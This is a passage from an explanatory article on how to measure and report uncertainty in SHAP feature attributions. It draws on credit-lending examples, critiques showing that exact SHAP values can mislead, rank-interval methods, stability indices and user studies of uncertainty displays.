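Changing the model can have a similar effect. In their gene experiment, Chen and colleagues first used the lasso, a regression method that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group. When they switched to the elastic net, which tends to keep such features together, the model itself spread the credit among related genes.

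Conditional values are calculated from the fitted model, so the model's errors affect them. "True to the data" means true to how the features vary together, but not necessarily to how they affect the outcome. Using conditional values therefore doesn't turn an attribution for one model into an estimate for the population.

### Which variance does each use need?

The fixed-model argument succeeds for some uses of SHAP values and fails for others, because the uses have different target quantities.

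| Use | Target quantity | Variance that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the deployed model | Property of that model | Explainer variance, and the sampling of audited cases for global claims |
| Reason given to an affected person | Property of that model | Explainer variance |
| Advice for a future application | Effect of a change under a later model | Training-data and training-procedure variance |
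| Validation before release | Property of the training process | Training-data, training-procedure and explainer variance |
| Scientific inference | Property of the population | Sampling of training cases, with a correction for bias |

**Audit of the deployed model.** An auditor who asks whether a credit model uses applicants' sex needs to examine the model that the lender runs. Retrained models are irrelevant unless the audit also covers how the lender produces new versions. But precise SHAP values don't guarantee a correct answer. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) presents a two-feature model for data that all lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, although the model's predictions clearly depend on that feature. This happens because SHAP also evaluates the model away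 from the ring, and the predictions there make the feature's contributions cancel. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that earlier researchers exploited such evaluations away from the data to make an unfair model look fair.

To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values. The explained cases then include combinations of feature values that the original data lack. They proved that if a feature's exact SHAP value is zero for every such combination, the model's predictions don't depend on that feature. A small average absolute KernelSHAP value over the shuffled data also justifies dropping the feature, even if KernelSHAP approximates the exact values poorly.

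A lender that gives an affected person a reason for its decision must make sure the reason is true of the model it used. If debt received 17.5 points and income 17.4, an explainer error of 1.8 points is too large to tell which contributed more, and the lender should run more samples or present the two as equally important. This year's reason wouldn't become false if next year's model produced a different main reason.

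An applicant who reduces her debt and applies again may face a new model. She needs to know how her score would change under that model, but an attribution only compares her with the average applicant. In the correlated example, lowering debt alone by one standard deviation reduces the predicted loss by 0.3 on average, with a standard error of 0.23. In about 9% of training sets, the same change would raise the predicted loss. Lowering both debt and repayments by one standard deviation reduces it by 0.6 on average, with a standard error of 0.07. A lender that checked retrained models would therefore advise her to lower both. This calculation assumes that the next model is trained on data from the same population, so it leaves out changes in the economy or in the lender's customers.

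When developers validate a model before release, they can still change the training process. A full bootstrap can show whether retraining often reverses the ranking of debt and repayments. If it does, the developers can combine the two features, report a joint attribution or choose a model that spreads credit more evenly.

**Scientific inference.** A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response needs a conclusion that holds for other patients, so they need to know how much the SHAP values vary across training datasets. That variance isn't enough, because retrained models can all share the same bias. A population interval addresses part of that bias, but it doesn't show that changing a gene's activity would change the response.

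### Can an exact SHAP value mislead?

A further objection is that variance misses the main fault of SHAP values. The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and co-authors argue that even exact SHAP values can misrepresent which features matter, so a narrow interval can surround a misleading number. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives an example with two yes/no features and four equally likely inputs. The table adds the SHAP values for all four inputs.

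| First feature | Second feature | Prediction | SHAP value of first | SHAP value of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

The top row is the case to explain. Whenever the first feature is 1, the prediction is 1, regardless of the second feature. Yet the first feature's SHAP value is zero and the second's is 0.25. The first feature gets zero because its two contributions cancel: adding it to the empty coalition raises the coalition's value from 0.75 to 1, while adding it after the second feature lowers the value from 1.25 to 1.

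*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) explains how to produce such cases. SHAP averages over inputs unrelated to the prediction being explained, here those where the first feature is 0. Someone who changes the model's output for those inputs can move the SHAP values almost at will.

They call a SHAP value misleading if it is zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) had called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". The later papers attribute the problem only to the value function and keep the Shapley formula.

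Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, responded to the objection that the examples are contrived by constructing similar cases for models with yes/no outputs and for models whose predictions change smoothly. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examined two decision trees from earlier publications. An irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases (about 20%) for one tree and 82 of 486 (about 17%) for the other. The 768 and 486 cases are all the possible combinations of feature values for each tree, counted equally, so the percentages don't measure how often real patients or applicants would be affected.

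A better reply is that SHAP values measure how each feature moved a prediction away from the average, and are a poor guide to which features were enough to settle it. One of the trees makes a diagnosis from symptoms such as vomiting and petechiae (small spots on the skin). For one patient without petechiae, that feature was irrelevant because other features guaranteed the diagnosis, but its SHAP value was −0.14. Vomiting was relevant and received only 0.04. In this tree, having petechiae is enough by itself for the same diagnosis, so their absence counts against it compared with the average case, and a negative value is sensible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* supports a similar limit, since it advises against these explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

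Marques-Silva and colleagues propose a replacement value function that gives a coalition 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the two-feature example, the first feature then receives 1 and the second 0. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) compared rankings from the SHAP software with those from their own program, nuSHAP, which uses this function. They found "essentially no correlation" between the two, but their figures vary more than that suggests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap of the leading features was 0.84 on the Iris dataset, 0.37 on Adult and zero on images of handwritten digits. The two methods often disagree, but this comparison can't show which one serves users better.

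The corrected scores would need a variance too. Suppose retraining changes the prediction in the second row of the table from 1 to 1.01. If only an identical prediction counts as guaranteed, the corrected scores jump from 1 and 0 to 0.5 each, while the SHAP values move by less than 0.01. A tolerance only changes where the jump happens. The choice of tolerance matters even in the original example. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* sets it at 0.5, and by its own definition a prediction of 1.5 then counts as similar to 1, which makes the second feature relevant as well. Any smaller tolerance gives the result the paper reports.

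Another defence of SHAP, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, relies on its role in published discoveries and the founding paper's more than 34,000 citations. They answer that popularity doesn't establish rigour. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues more modestly that misleading special cases don't justify abandoning a method that does more good than harm, though it admits that this balance is hard to measure. It also notes that SHAP values reproduce the coefficients of a linear model and the curves of an additive one. The known failures depend on interactions between features, so a lender using a model with strong interactions has more reason to worry.

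Variance can still be useful despite this critique, but the choice of target comes first. If every retrained model were identical to the one in the table, the first feature's SHAP value would be zero each time, with no variance. A reader who took that zero to mean the feature didn't matter would be wrong, and an interval would only make the mistake look better supported.

### Do interpretable models escape the problem?

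A lender could avoid SHAP by using a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear regression. This removes explainer variance and can prevent the misreading just described. The two-feature example is a tree with three leaves, and anyone can see from it that the first feature determines the prediction.

It doesn't remove training-data variance. The coefficients in the correlated example are just as uncertain, relative to their size, as the SHAP values calculated from them. A small tree may split first on a different feature after retraining, which changes every explanation it gives.

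Ordinary regression has a practical advantage because statisticians have long had formulas for the standard errors of its coefficients. Penalised regressions and trees usually need a bootstrap, as SHAP values do.

The fixed-model argument also applies to readable models. A lender that scores applicants with a points table can tell an applicant how many points she lost for high debt without giving a standard error, since those are the points it used. An economist who cites the same table as evidence that debt causes default should give a standard error.

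### Do explanations improve decisions?

Showing an overseer an interval helps only if it changes what the overseer does. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested how SHAP explanations without intervals affect decisions. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The study used five datasets, one containing real card payments and the others covering maternal health, income and two kinds of credit.

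Participants saw the model's risk score, sometimes with a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence. The researchers randomly chose which of eight versions of Shapley values to show, and included cases with no explanation for comparison.

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds with no explanation, and all of these differences were within the range of chance. The odds of higher confidence were 1.58 times as high with conditional values and 1.55 times as high with a version based on counterfactuals, which are altered cases that get a different prediction.

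The paper's abstract says that explanations consistently increased confidence, but the effect varied between versions. For marginal values, the most common kind, the factor was only 1.11, with a standard error of 0.14, which is compatible with no effect. The accuracy results are also imprecise. For conditional values, the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If a participant were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the interval would allow for an accuracy of 73% to 85% with one.

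Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret the results as a warning about automation bias. The evidence for this is indirect, because participants' greater confidence doesn't show that they accepted more of the model's mistakes. The study also included so few professionals that it provides little evidence about how experienced analysts behave after months of using such a system.

The study is a good reason not to assume that an extra chart improves decisions, and the same caution applies to error bars. No participant saw an interval, so the study doesn't show whether intervals would reduce unwarranted confidence. An interval would help if it made people less confident mainly when they were wrong. If it lowered their confidence equally in every case, it might only slow them down. A very narrow interval could even make them more confident, especially if it covered only explainer variance and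 they thought it also covered variance over training datasets.

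## What should a report of SHAP values say about uncertainty?

An error bar on a SHAP value is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what varied between runs. In the earlier example with two training sets, the attribution to debt had a standard deviation of 1 point when the lender reran only SHAP. The standard deviation rose to 2.2 points when the lender also changed the training seed, and to 4.6 points when the lender changed the training data too. Two correct charts of the same attribution could therefore have error bars of very different lengths.

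### What the lender needs to disclose

The lender should first state which quantity it is estimating, such as the attribution in the model that made the decision or the average attribution over possible training sets. It should then list what it resampled and what it held fixed, because "bootstrap" alone could mean resampling the training cases, the explained cases or SHAP's coalitions.

The lender should also report the number of retrainings. If an attribution is positive in 91% of retrainings, that percentage has a standard error of 9 percentage points after 10 retrainings and 1.3 after 500. For the background data, the lender should give the source, the number of rows and whether every model used the same rows. It should also name the sources of variance it didn't measure, since readers may otherwise assume they contribute none.

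### Summaries of a single attribution

An interval is most useful when the size of an attribution matters. If the reader only needs its sign, the share of retrainings that give the same sign is simpler.

The sign share is not the probability that a feature truly raises the risk. Suppose the lender with two correlated features had trained a model that gave debt a SHAP value of 0.15 and repayments a value of 1.05. A bootstrap would centre on those values, so debt would be positive in about 63% of runs and repayments in 99%, even though their true effects are equal.

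When the lender gives a short list of reasons, it can report how often each feature enters the top k. In an example, Hwang and colleagues report the median attribution of each of Alice's features, its range of attributions, its range of ranks and how often it appeared in the top three. Her savings status had the highest median, but its rank varied from first to fourth and it made the top three in only three of five SHAP runs. The same format would work for retrained models.

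Hwang and colleagues put a feature in the "stable core" if it makes the top three in at least four of five runs. They offer this rule as an illustration and haven't validated it. Five runs are too few for the rule to be reliable. A feature that makes the top three in 60% of all possible runs would pass about 34% of the time, and one that does so in 80% would fail about 26% of the time.

### Why separate intervals don't settle a ranking

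Whether debt ranks above repayments depends on the difference between their attributions, whose variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_1-\phi_2)=\mathrm{Var}(\phi_1)+\mathrm{Var}(\phi_2)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_1,\phi_2)$$

Separate intervals for two attributions leave out the covariance between their errors. In the correlated example, each attribution has a standard error of 0.45. The difference between them has a standard error of 0.89, rather than the 0.64 it would have if the errors were independent, because the errors usually have opposite signs.

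The errors in two attributions can also be correlated. Suppose income receives 10 points and debt 8, each with a standard error of 2, and the correlation between their errors is 0.95. The two intervals overlap heavily, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.8 to 3.2, so income almost always ranks higher. The analyst can find this interval by subtracting debt's attribution from income's in each retrained model and measuring the spread of the differences.

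With 20 features there are 190 pairs to compare. If all the features were equally important, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce nine or ten false differences on average. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, adjust the tests to limit the chance of even one wrong ordering, then use the results to calculate an interval for each feature's rank. If, out of ten features, two are clearly more important than debt and five are clearly less important, debt ranks between third and fifth. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) also derives rank intervals from pairwise differences.

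In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, bootstrapping the ranks directly didn't always give the intended coverage. Their own intervals covered all the true ranks nearly 100% of the time, against a target of 90%, so they were wider than necessary. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) objects that correcting for comparisons between every pair of features makes it much harder to establish any order.

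Neuhof and Benjamini mostly held the model fixed and sampled the cases to be explained. They also applied their method to 10 and then 40 random forests, each trained on 3,000 COMPAS cases, using permutation importance instead of SHAP. The resulting confidence intervals describe the average importance over retrainings, which can be estimated precisely even when individual models disagree. Suppose the difference in importance between two features is normally distributed across retrainings, with a mean equal to a quarter of its standard deviation. Their order reverses in 40% of retrainings, yet 400 independent retrainings would put the mean difference five standard errors from zero. A lender that wants to know whether the next model will give the same main reason needs the 40% reversal rate.

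### Measuring the distance between two rankings

An analyst who compares many explanations may want one number for how much two rankings differ. The top-k Jaccard distance compares the sets of leading features, A and B:

$$D_{\mathrm{Jac}}=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, and it ignores the order within each set. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the lists at every depth and gives more weight to the top. In the version used by Hwang and colleagues, with d features,

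$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^{d},\qquad p=1-\frac{1}{d}$$

A<sub>ℓ</sub> is the share of the first ℓ features that the two lists have in common. Subtracting RBO from 1 gives a distance. The table compares three lists against the ranking debt, repayments, income, age.

| Second ranking | Top-3 Jaccard distance | 1 − RBO |
|---|---|---|
| repayments, debt, income, age | 0 | 0.25 |
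| debt, repayments, age, income | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| repayments, debt, age, income | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Jaccard distance is unaffected by the change of leading feature in the first row, and RBO changes little when the top-three set changes in the second row. The better measure depends on whether the reader sees an ordered list or an unordered set of reasons.

### Grouped attributions

When debt and repayments often swap places in the ranking, the lender can add their attributions and report the total, or treat the pair as one player in the Shapley calculation, so that both features are always present or absent together. The two methods agree if the model has no interactions among three or more features, but can differ otherwise. For example, suppose a contribution arises only when debt, repayments and income are all present. Adding the attributions gives the pair two-thirds of the contribution, because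 each feature gets a third. Treating the pair as one player gives it half, because it shares the contribution equally with income.

Groups of features should make sense to the reader, and the lender should preferably choose them before seeing the applicant's results. A group's total can also hide information. If one feature receives +10 points and the other −10, the total is zero although the model uses both. So an auditor checking whether a model uses sex should not accept a group that combines sex with other features.

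### How people read uncertain explanations

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) tested uncertainty ranges on attributions. Participants accepted or rejected wines with the help of a model that showed how much each of five chemical measurements added to a quality score. In one version, each attribution had a range reflecting possible measurement error, not variation in the training data.

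Among the 131 online participants in the analysis, the ranges increased the average decision time from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds. They had no significant effect on trust, confidence or accuracy compared with plain attributions. Participants made 12.0 correct decisions out of 15 with the ranges and 12.6 without them. The researchers deliberately chose cases where the model did well, so the study couldn't show whether ranges help people notice its mistakes.

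Interviews with 12 other people revealed two misreadings. One participant thought that an attribution of −0.1 should have been positive. She used its uncertainty of 1.0 to justify raising her estimate of the wine's score by a full point. Another became less certain about the total score after seeing its uncertainty divided among the features, although the total uncertainty hadn't changed.

Wang and colleagues also tried shrinking the uncertain attributions and shifting their credit to other features. This increased trust, and participants made about 1.3 more correct decisions than with plain attributions. But for a declined applicant, shrinking the attributions without changing the model would misstate how the model reached her score.

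Technical readers can misunderstand uncertainty too. In the user study in *FINCH* (2025), all the participants had extensive experience with machine learning, but one initially mistook the uncertainty of the explanation for the uncertainty of the prediction. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that some users confused the band around a forecast with the forecast itself. Participants in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) suggested giving lay users a simpler explanation than experts.

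Developers can also use uncertainty to choose an explanation without displaying the uncertainty itself. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), 31 people tried to identify handwritten digits after researchers hid the parts that an explanation marked as important. The participants made errors on 30.7% of images with explanations chosen for low uncertainty, and on 25.7% with standard LIME. This suggests that the low-uncertainty explanations marked more informative parts. The strength of the evidence is unclear, because the reported standard errors of 0.3 points imply a far smaller p-value than the reported 0.028.

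### Two reports on the same applicant

Suppose the lender whose model uses two correlated features refuses anyone whose predicted loss score is more than 1 above average. The applicant's SHAP values are 0.6 for debt and 0.6 for repayments, which put her score 1.2 above average, so the lender refuses her. Assume that a bootstrap reproduces the standard errors calculated earlier. The lender could give a technical assessor the following description of the method.

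| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | The applicant's average attributions over training sets of 200 cases |
| Resampled | The 200 training cases, with replacement |
| Held fixed | The applicant's details, the two features, the type of model and the background means |
| Retrainings | 500 |
| Background | Known population means, the same for every model |
| Variance covered | Training data; the training procedure and the SHAP calculation have no random steps |
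| Not covered | Bias from a wrong type of model, and changes in the population |

The results would follow in a second table.

| | Attribution | Standard error | 95% interval | Positive in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.3 to 1.5 | 91% of runs |
| Repayments | 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.3 to 1.5 | 91% of runs |
| Debt minus repayments | 0 | 0.89 | −1.8 to 1.8 | 50% of runs |
| Debt and repayments together | 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.9 to 1.5 | all runs |

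The assessor can see that the data support the combined attribution but not a ranking of the two features. The applicant needs a reason that is true of the model and a useful indication of what to change:

> We declined your application because our model predicted a higher loss than we accept. The main reason was your existing borrowing. Your total debt and monthly repayments are both well above average. We give them as one reason because they usually rise and fall together, and we cannot reliably separate their effects with our data. Reducing both would lower your predicted loss. We may update the model before you apply again, so we cannot promise a particular result.

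This letter would also be accurate if the SHAP values had been 0.15 for debt and 1.05 for repayments. It names both features because "existing borrowing" alone could be too vague where the law requires specific reasons. It leaves out the intervals because they wouldn't help her decide what to do.

### Is there a threshold for "stable enough"?

Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, use published bands for the stability of selected features. Scores below 0.40 are poor, and scores above 0.75 are excellent. The measure, which Sarah Nogueira and colleagues proposed in 2018, is approximately

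$$1-\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}p_j(1-p_j)}{\frac{k}{d}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)}$$

Here p<sub>j</sub> is the share of runs that select feature j, and k is the number of features selected out of d. A score of 1 means that every run selects the same features, and random selection scores about 0. Suppose a lender reports three of ten features as reasons. Two are the same in every run, and the third is debt in half the runs and repayments in the other half. The score is 0.76, which counts as excellent even though the third reason varies between runs.

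Wallsberger and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples from each of two synthetic datasets and selected the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values. These selections scored 0.73 on one dataset and 0.69 on the other, both just below the excellent band, but they rarely or almost never included all six relevant features.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI):

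$$\mathrm{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

The drift, Δ, is the average distance between an explanation and the one obtained after a small change. Separate versions of the index measure the effects of input noise, redundant features, model updates, shifts in the data and the passage of time. Sengupta and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest of these scores as well as the average, because the average can hide a serious failure. The version for model updates compares explanations from different training checkpoints or seeds, so it doesn't measure variance over training datasets.

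An analyst could apply the same formula to models trained on new samples. In the correlated example, the average distance between two models' attributions is 0.74, which gives an ERI of 0.58. For the pair's combined attribution, the distance is 0.16 and the ERI is 0.86. Multiplying the loss score by 100 would reduce these ERIs to about 0.01 and 0.06, even though the lending would be the same. Sengupta and colleagues' benchmark uses normalised distances to avoid this problem, but any cutoff would then depend on the normalisation.

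As the paper acknowledges, an explanation that never changes gets a perfect ERI even if it is uninformative. The published scores are also a doubtful basis for a cutoff. They include a drift of −0.29 for SHAP, but drift is a distance and can't be negative. The researchers' own explanation method also has zero drift by construction.

Hwang and colleagues instead compare disagreement with a random baseline. Their Mallows model generates random variations of a common ranking, and each additional pair of features reversed multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant q. They then calculate the probability that five random rankings would disagree at least as much as the five observed ones. This probability was 0.002 for Alice and 0.68 for the median German Credit applicant. In their main baselines, they varied q between 0.3 and 0.5 because about 0.4 matched the variability they observed. Because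 q was chosen this way, the baseline can identify unusually unstable explanations, but it can't show how much instability is acceptable.

The AI Act's provisions on explanation, transparency and accuracy don't set a numerical limit for the stability of SHAP values, although the harmonised standards could set one.

A lender can base its own threshold on the consequences of an error. For example, it might advise applicants to change a feature only if the change would raise the predicted loss in fewer than 5% of retrainings. In the correlated example, reducing debt alone fails this test because it raises the predicted loss in 9% of retrainings, while reducing debt and repayments together passes easily. The lender should choose the percentage before seeing the results.

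### Cost and large models

In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, one SHAP run for 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or 9.6 seconds per applicant. At that speed, running SHAP on 200 retrained models would take 32 minutes for one applicant and 200 days for all 9,000. A lender could train and store the 200 models before release, then run SHAP on them only for a validation sample and for applicants whose explanations need checking. For tree models, TreeSHAP would reduce the computing time. The statistical summaries add little time, since Neuhof and Benjamini's faster ranking method took about a tenth as long as TreeSHAP.

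A lender may be unable to afford to train a very large model repeatedly. If only the last stage of training uses the lender's own data, the lender can repeat just that stage and state that the earlier stages were held fixed. The interval then leaves out any variance from the earlier stages.

A few full retrainings can reveal a serious problem but can't rule one out. If an attribution is negative in 9% of training sets, five independent retrainings would still all give a positive value 62% of the time. If the lender can't retrain at all, it should report training-data variance as "not estimated", even if it has a precise standard error for the SHAP calculation.
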